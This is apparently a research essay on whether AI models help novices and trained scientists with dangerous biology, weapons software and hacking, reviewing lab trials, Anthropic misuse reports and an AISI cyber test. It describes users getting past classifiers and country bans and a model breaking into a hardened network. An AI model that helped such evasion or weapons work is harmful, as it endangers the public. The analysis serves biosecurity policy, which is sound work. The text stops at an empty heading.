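*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial for which Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen out dangerous requests and answers, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

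The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no biology lessons. They got a list of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included supplies they did not need, and had to work out the rest alone. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that no human expert could help.

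The five tasks began with a warm-up in measuring very small amounts of liquid and ended with a measurement of RNA. The middle three were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Hong and colleagues call these three the core sequence because together they model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code.

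The trial was well protected against researcher bias. The team registered its main measure before the work began, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work ended, but before it knew who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

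These novices differed from the general public. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a general average of 100. They were much more like bright students with no laboratory experience than like Amodei's disturbed loner.

### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

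So few people succeeded that one or two different outcomes could change the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. If one more person with models had succeeded, and one fewer without them, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

The split of the nine successes between the groups is weak evidence about whether models helped. If models made no difference, each success would be about equally likely to come from either group, and exactly four of the nine would come from the group with models about 25% of the time. If models doubled the odds of success, about two thirds of the successes should come from that group, but exactly four of the nine would still do so about 10% of the time. The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by roughly two and a half to one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand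 should now be about 70% confident in no effect. The result favours no effect over a tripling more strongly, by about six to one.

Hong and colleagues make the same point with statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even for a tripling, the chance was 73%.

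The team had expected many more participants to finish the core sequence. Based on pilot work, it predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. However, the beginners found two of the tasks far harder than expected. The team had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did.

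### Signs of help with single tasks

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the team included all participants in the analysis. The table gives the success rates, with the core sequence for comparison.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
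| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts rather than four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, the team did not correct for testing several tasks, and with four separate tests the chance of at least one false positive is almost one in five. A modest real benefit still seems the most likely explanation, because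 the success rates, speed and number of attempts were all better with models.

The internet group's cell culture result may matter more for controls that depend on few people having expertise than the difference between the groups does. Biologists usually learn cell culture beside someone experienced, because it requires clean technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the beginners in the internet group learned it within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. At least for this skill, the assumption that expertise passes mainly from person to person was already weak before chatbots.

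Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and in people's skill. For a further task of the same general kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 with AI (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and a probability of about 85% that AI would help at all. For the core sequence, the same method gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than the registered one, but several variants gave similar overall results.

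A ratio of 1.42 could matter a lot in a long project. Raising the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 70%, which is about the same ratio, would make a ten-stage project nearly thirty times as likely to succeed. This assumes that the help is equally good at every stage, which the trial gives some reason to doubt. Three gains of 1.42 in a row would multiply to almost 2.9, which is above the upper limit for the core sequence by either method. Help with some stages did not make up for the lack of help with assembling DNA.

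The group with models also got further before failing. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. A further analysis that accounted for this estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

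Getting further on a task without finishing it might still help someone who has more than eight weeks. A person who has reached the last step can keep trying, and is much closer to finishing than someone who never worked out which supplies to order. But the group with models did fall behind on one step, the final one in assembling DNA, so an early lead did not always last.

### What the novices did with the models

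Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly biased against AI, because participants with models could split their answers among products from three companies. The result still fits the view that watching someone do a manual task teaches more than reading about it.

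This finding only partly supports the sceptics. If video conveys some tacit knowledge better than text, a chatbot's written answer is a poor substitute for a teacher. But the video is free and anyone can watch it, so a government that refuses a student a visa does not stop them from seeing the demonstration. A model that could choose the right video and comment on the user's own attempt might combine the advantages of video and written answers.

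Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without access to the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with access became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attributed the change to the limits of the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

Neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more pictures predicted success at cell culture. Heavier use may still help, since people may turn to a model most when things are going badly. General ability, as measured by the reasoning test, was a better predictor, at least among these participants and with these models. A score one standard deviation higher, or about 15 points, went with nearly double the odds of success.

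### What the trial left out

Active Site gave its participants several things that a person working in secret would have to find, and the trial did not test whether anyone could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than the real procedure. Active Site says that producing the harmless virus is probably easier than making influenza. Success in the trial therefore falls far short of the ability to make a dangerous virus, let alone a weapon.

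Other conditions made the work harder than it might be outside the trial. Participants had 156 hours in total and could not study the subject at home. Someone with a strong motive might spend years on the problem, ask experts innocent-sounding questions, or recruit a friend with some training. The trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, so their motivation differed from a terrorist's.

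These omissions affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison between the groups, since both groups worked under the same conditions. But they could affect the comparison too. If a model is especially good at helping people find suppliers or plan a laboratory, the trial missed some of its benefit. If it is no help in getting past a supplier's checks, its benefit over the whole process would be smaller than its benefit in the laboratory work alone.

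### Wrong advice before the bench

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of why the models had not helped more. They went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and pick a suitable method for joining them. These choices require only information and can be made at a desk, so a language model should be most useful at this stage.

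Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original study recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and the notebooks showed that a lot of these people then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

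The models often caused these errors by recommending the wrong pieces or supplies. Hong and colleagues had already found that people with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than people without, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. AISI found a similar weakness in its own tests, where models released up to October 2025 could look up DNA sequences but struggled to complete a whole design.

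The rise from 21% to 41% overstates how much people would have gained from better advice. The reclassification cuts the group from 56 people to 29, and everyone it removes had failed, so the success rate had to go up. The 29 who remain found a workable plan despite bad advice, so they were probably more careful, able or persistent than the others, and those qualities would also help them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed anyway, and say only that the hands-on success rate could be "as high as 41%".

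Correct advice on this single problem might have made no difference, or it might have given the group with models a lead of 14 percentage points over the internet group, which had a success rate of 18%. The effect depends on how the 31 people who requested materials but ended up without a workable plan would have done with a correct one. By a rough calculation, if all 31 had still failed, the group with models would have had 12 successes out of 77, or 16%. If they had succeeded half as often as the 29 with workable plans, the group would have had about 18 successes, or 24%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29, it would have had about 25, or 32%.

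The reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier. More than half of the people with models who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, which was a failure of explicit knowledge. But 17 of the 29 with workable plans still failed, so lack of manual skill, lack of time or some other practical difficulty evidently stopped many people too. The published figures also cover only people with models, so they don't show whether the internet group chose its pieces any better.

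According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that did the most damage, and they cope much better with badly worded questions. The second improvement may especially help beginners, who often leave out facts an expert would mention. The researchers expect that future trials could find larger benefits. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by watching beginners work with the newer models, and beginners with a correct plan would still have to do the practical work. One of the researchers, Nelly Mak, had also co-written the article by Jia and colleagues in which they argued, nine days earlier, that inexperience gives little protection. The central finding doesn't depend on that opinion, though, because the notebooks record which pieces people used.

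### Smaller trials

A pilot study at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory gave slightly better results for the models, but it had only ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten were laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine exercise that takes about three days.

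On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people with the model and two without. If the model made no difference, a lead at least as large as the first attempt's would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck, so the study is a poor test of whether a model can replace a human adviser.

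The pilot is more useful for its observations. In early preparations, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and watch through a camera, expecting beginners to prefer it. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. These problems arose when people tried to apply general advice to a particular machine, which is where Ouagrham-Gormley expects written instructions to fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues think developers could make use of this by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for some laboratory equipment, but such refusals would also inconvenience many honest students.

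AISI has also run laboratory studies, but has published little about them. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that novices with a model's help "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning practical work with real chemicals and organisms. Without the number of people who tried or the results of a comparison group, we can infer little about uplift from this. The same statement would be true of the Active Site trial, where four people with models finished the core sequence, but so did five without them. AISI has said it aims to release more of these results.

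These trials and Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, which found no sign of a benefit, suggest that models up to mid-2025 gave beginners a small advantage at best. The much larger gains in written tests did not fully carry over to the laboratory. Applying this conclusion to the models of late 2026 would be risky, because they give better advice and none of these trials tested them.

### What a decisive repeat would need

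If the tasks stayed equally hard and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, a repeat of the Active Site trial would need roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as before, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With easier tasks that about 30% of the internet group could finish, around 150 per group would be enough. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A trial with fewer than 90 people per group could probably detect a gain that large.

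The choice of task is therefore as important as the number of participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since their own was too easy to separate the groups. But if nearly everyone fails, as in Active Site's trial, there are too few successes to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest splitting the work into independent parts and letting people try each one even if they failed the one before. Active Site let people try virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture. It would have learned more about virus production if it had given everyone healthy cells.

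Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such studies should aim for statistical significance. People differ too much in ability and motivation, they argue, so it is better to record in detail where and how a model changes what they do. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports them to some extent, since the notebooks were more informative than the headline result. But a government deciding whether a control still works needs to know how many more people can succeed, and it cannot learn that by closely observing ten volunteers. Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence in a large trial.

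Cost is a smaller obstacle than finding skilled organisers and enough time. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million, though it should cost less because most expenses are fixed. Skilled organisers are harder to find, and the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. METR notes that developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

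METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, to check whether the quicker written tests are reliable. A developer could then tighten the safeguards on a model already in use if a trial showed that stronger ones were needed. This would not work for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall. METR therefore wants companies to build and practise their safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

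The participants in a new trial would also need more practice with the models. Four hours of training may have been too little, and people outside a trial might have months to learn what works, or might use tools that others have built around a model. But if the organisers coach everyone intensively, they will learn what a model can do for a skilled user rather than for an ordinary beginner. They could give models to two groups and coach only one of them.

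For judging personnel-based controls, the most useful addition to these trials would be a group with an experienced human adviser and no AI. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials both compared a model with the internet, but student vetting and limits on teaching restrict access to people. Suppose 7% of beginners succeed with the internet, 14% with a model and 50% with a good teacher. The model doubles the success rate but provides only about a sixth of the teacher's benefit, so keeping people away from teachers would still make a large difference. If the teacher raised the rate only to 16%, the model would be almost as good as the teacher, but restricting access to teachers would have offered little protection even without the model.

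## What trained scientists, engineers and hackers gain

Many of the beginners in the laboratory trials could not tell a workable plan from a faulty one, and they had only weeks to practise. A working scientist usually can, and also has a laboratory and years of practice. This is the main reason to expect trained users to gain from AI models first. A model should be able to help people who lack only one or two parts of what a difficult project requires before it can take a complete beginner through the whole project. If so, a trial in which novices gain little is weak evidence that scientists would also gain little.

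### First and most

The few trials with trained people fit this argument, but they tested only written work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, half the participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though both gains could have been due to chance. Anthropic found a clearer effect in a 2026 trial with 33 participants. In an exercise on planning a biological catastrophe, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable.

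Nobody appears to have published a trial of trained users doing laboratory work. Scientists differ so much in experience that two small groups would rarely be comparable. A trial could avoid this by giving each person two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing that person's two results.

Whether trained users also gain most depends on the measure. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models more than tripled novices' accuracy, while the biologists in Anthropic's trial improved by a factor of about 1.7. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but people who start near zero can easily multiply their score. For security, the level someone reaches matters more than the multiple, and trained people start much closer to a dangerous level.

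The best reason to keep worrying about novices is their number. Suppose that one adult in a million would commit mass murder if they could. A country with 250 million adults would have 250 such people, but only 0.25 of them, on average, would be among its 250,000 trained biologists. A biologist would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Biologists may once have had that large an advantage on hard projects, but it shrinks as models get better at helping beginners.

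This calculation assumes that everyone acts alone and for their own reasons. A government can hire scientists who have no wish to hurt anyone, without telling them what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Skilled people seldom want to kill strangers, as Amodei points out, but that gives little protection in such a case, and neither does a background check for bad intentions.

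### Smaller teams and wider specialists

If trained users gain most, the number of experts stays the same, but a programme may need fewer of them. That is a different problem for vetting from the one Amodei describes.

Recruitment can expose a secret programme. A scientist may refuse the job and tell someone about it, or a visa officer may notice an odd application. If a programme needs 20 specialists and each recruitment has a 5% chance of exposing it, the programme has about a 36% chance of staying hidden. If AI models let eight specialists do the same work, that chance rises to 66%, even though the vetting of each person works as well as before.

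A good model may also help a specialist move into a neighbouring field. The British scheme for foreign students and researchers covers particular subjects, so someone who trains in an unlisted one does not have to apply. If they can later get from a model much of what a colleague in a listed field would have told them, their degree is a poorer guide to what they can do. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist similarly had to work outside his field, with bacteria.

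AI assistants probably help trained people most with work done on a computer. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves, and that expert users can test and revise far more designs than before. In the early examples, people still do the physical experiments. GovAI expects that sophisticated users could explore dangerous designs considerably faster.

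### Five biology cases

Direct evidence about what trained users do with AI comes mostly from the companies that sell it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no other company had published such evidence about its own service. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and most had links to state institutions. Three cases mainly concerned viruses and two mainly toxins. All the research was dual-use, meaning it could serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

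One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about an early-stage bird flu project. Anthropic's safety classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic thinks the help was limited and mostly clerical. That description is slightly odd, because the help included designing studies and analysing data, which laboratories normally leave to trained staff.

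Another user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experiments and statistics. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and described access to high-containment facilities. The classifiers didn't block the work, because the research openly aimed to make a virus less harmful.

The two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had built the classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, but these scientists were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. A safeguard designed to stop novices can therefore miss trained users almost entirely, even when it works as intended.

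In the remaining case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research at a military institute. Anthropic then investigated the platform that sent the request, which served dozens of life scientists, and banned the accounts behind it. The operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same project's research outputs. Anthropic infers from this that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

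The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an unspecified number had notable dual-use potential.

### Did the scientists intend harm?

Anthropic thinks its five cases show that state-linked groups are doing significant dual-use research and are willing to break its rules to use Claude for it. It does not treat the cases as evidence that a biological attack is imminent, and it writes of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

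Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that "it is not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The diseases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. A military institute's involvement does not prove there is a weapons programme either, since the American armed forces also pay for research on infections that could affect their troops. To judge the cases, Koblentz would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, their funding and any other signs that the country had an active programme.

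The scientists tried to hide who they were. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says that scientists may also simply want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe. This seems the likelier explanation for most of the 35 research efforts. The five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were worrying, are harder to judge.

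Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these cases. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, and it already runs similar programmes. It understandably withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries because naming them could expose people to harm, but this means outsiders cannot check the account. However, the company also admitted that several of the projects got past its safeguards, which does not help its reputation. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised it for publishing the cases but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary. Other AI companies may have similar cases and keep them private.

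The cases are also weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour may save weeks, but scientists who can do the research can presumably also write the application. Still, if Anthropic's account is accurate, trained scientists value the help enough to go to some trouble for it.

Student vetting and clearances would not have stopped any of this, because the scientists seem to have already had posts in their own countries. Anthropic bans users in certain countries to limit what such people can learn from its models, but the users in all five cases got past the ban.

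### Weapons engineers without programmers

The biology cases leave open whether a model replaced anybody, but a case from Yemen is clearer. According to Anthropic, a group in the north of the country was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, using one to write software, another to do research and a third to check the first one's work.

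The group already had the hardware and some expertise with it, so Claude filled a particular gap. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. Within hours of an apparently unsuccessful rocket test, the group's members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

One failed test does not show that the help was poor, because well-staffed rocket programmes have failed tests too and the published account does not establish whether the software was at fault. The group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so even after Anthropic banned its accounts, it kept some of what it had gained.

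A government trying to detect this programme by watching which engineers it hired would have had fewer people to look for. But programmers are common, and few countries vet them as they vet nuclear scientists. The case is good evidence that a model can do the work of several ordinary specialists, but much weaker evidence that it can replace an experienced warhead designer.

Two other cases involve people who already worked in or near the field. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer used Claude to write a weapons proposal of more than 200 pages. The user had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile expert would, then revised it. An engineer would once have needed a senior colleague for this criticism, and a busy colleague might have read only one draft.

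The other case involved a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, writing software for military drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team. Eight of them showed only ordinary freelance work, so anyone reviewing those users' normal activity would have found little to object to.

### Hacking

Skill used to be nearly the only barrier to hacking. An attacker also needs a computer and an internet connection, but most people already have those, and much of the software is free. If AI models can substitute for expertise in any field, the effect should appear in hacking first.

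*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published through Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

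Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Five years earlier, using 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-resourced and technically mature operation.

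Guru and colleagues chose accounts that had left enough detail to classify, and the most skilled attackers presumably leave less, so the sample could hide a real link between skill and danger. The study also counts what people used the model for, not what they achieved, and it has no comparison group of hackers without AI. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

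Most of the users also wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and this technique was the best marker of a dangerous user.

By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack. It had found a political activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator each running campaigns against many victims. It judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators used to infer that a government was probably behind an advanced attack, but they can no longer do so with much confidence.

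In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but probably not to change their basic goals. In November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

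Both accounts could be true if AI mainly saves labour. A hacker who could already attack one poorly defended company can now attack many without learning anything new. This is another example of the small-team problem, and counting hackers would not reveal it.

### A network that fell every time

A test in late 2026 went further, because the model worked without a hacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The new network had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. The NCSC reviewed its design, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure.

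GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its median time was about 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year, failed every time. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

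The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that AISI had switched off the safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version could not expect the same result against a real company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes an outside test, also reports less alarming results. The model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, which may be enough to explain the difference.

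AISI's test had no user for the model to help, so it did not measure uplift in the usual sense. Under the test's conditions, whoever started the run would have needed very little skill. A control that depends on few people knowing how to hack gives almost no protection against a model that can do all the hacking itself.

### Why hacking may be a poor guide

We should not expect the same in biology or nuclear engineering. A model attacking a network gets the result of most commands within seconds, and a failed attempt usually sets it back very little, so it can try many things in 15 hours. In the Active Site trial, people learning to keep human cells alive had to wait at every attempt for the cells to grow, which even an excellent adviser cannot speed up much.

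Suppose that a hacking project and a biology project would each take 100 days without AI. The hackers spend 95 of those days at a computer, while the biologists spend 30 at a computer and 70 in the laboratory. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the hackers finish in about 15 days and the biologists in 73. Even if the computer work took no time, the biologists would still need 70 days in the laboratory. Good advice could also prevent some failed experiments, and if it cut the laboratory time by a third, the biology project would take about 50 days. The biologists would still save much less time than the hackers, but the saving would matter to a programme that was short of time or staff.

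Hacking also requires no material that is hard to get, whereas a novice with perfect instructions for a nuclear or biological weapon would still have to obtain plutonium or a closely guarded pathogen. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the skill barrier will collapse in other fields as it has in hacking.

It is less reassuring about trained users, many of whom already have the materials and equipment they need. The data the bird flu researcher shared with Claude suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. The Yemeni group had a rocket to fire. A lack of knowledge may be most of what still stops people in that position, which would make their situation more like a hacker's than a novice's.

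AI may also help with procurement. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to find foreign intermediaries and draft enquiries that hid who the goods were for. Some of the goods came under European trade controls. Claude did much of a procurement clerk's work, and the activity was hard to detect because each request looked like normal business. But the goods were commercial products such as sensors and solar-cell materials, which are far easier to buy than anything a nuclear weapon needs, and the published account does not show how many reached Russia.

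## Expert forecasts of the added risk

Trials and misuse cases show what people can do with a model, but a government deciding how much to rely on vetting also wants to know how much more likely a disaster has become. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so researchers cannot calculate the odds from past cases. They instead use expert elicitation, structured surveys in which specialists give numerical estimates. They often put the same questions to superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests. The main estimates concern epidemics, so they are little help in judging nuclear clearances.

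### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey.

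Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median specialist put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing human extinction at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. For an engineered pathogen that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 3% and 0.8%.

For smaller attacks, the specialists gave the lower forecasts. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.038 such attacks by non-state groups and 0.15 by states. It is odd to rate extinction as fairly likely but a large attack as so unlikely. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to extinction, or that the specialists were thinking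 of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of the benefits and dangers of research, still treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available. Many participants had good forecasting records, and they had heard from specialists and had incentives to do well. These are good reasons to prefer the forecasts to one person's guess. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the near future, and seven specialists are too few to represent a field.

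### From 0.3% to 1.5% a year

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a given level of ability by early 2026.

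The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, so the wide gap between the two groups in 2022 did not reappear. However, the two studies asked about different events.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts knew biology well but evidently underestimated how fast the models were improving.

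This mistake makes the 0.3% hard to interpret. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model passes the test, cannot consistently give the model more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once a model has passed, that person should either raise their estimate to 1.5% or decide that passing indicates less risk than they had thought. Later respondents may have decided that passing indicates less risk. When the institute asked 77 people a similar question after o3's result, the median was again 0.3%. They were a different group and may have expected better safeguards, but their answer is hard to reconcile with a fivefold rise in risk.

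Another pair of answers is also hard to reconcile. For a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for the test score. Yet a high test score only suggests that a model might help people, whereas in the influenza scenario AI has already helped a huge number of them. The experts may have treated both as a general sign of danger without working out how many more people could do harm. Or they may think, like Batalis, that motive is scarcer than skill, so that even a vast increase in ability would add little risk, but then it is unclear why a test score should matter so much.

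The experts predicted that three measures would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Their forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept the strongest models' files private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and if the law made suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. But these experts had underestimated the models, and the reduction depends on companies and governments adopting the measures.

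### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

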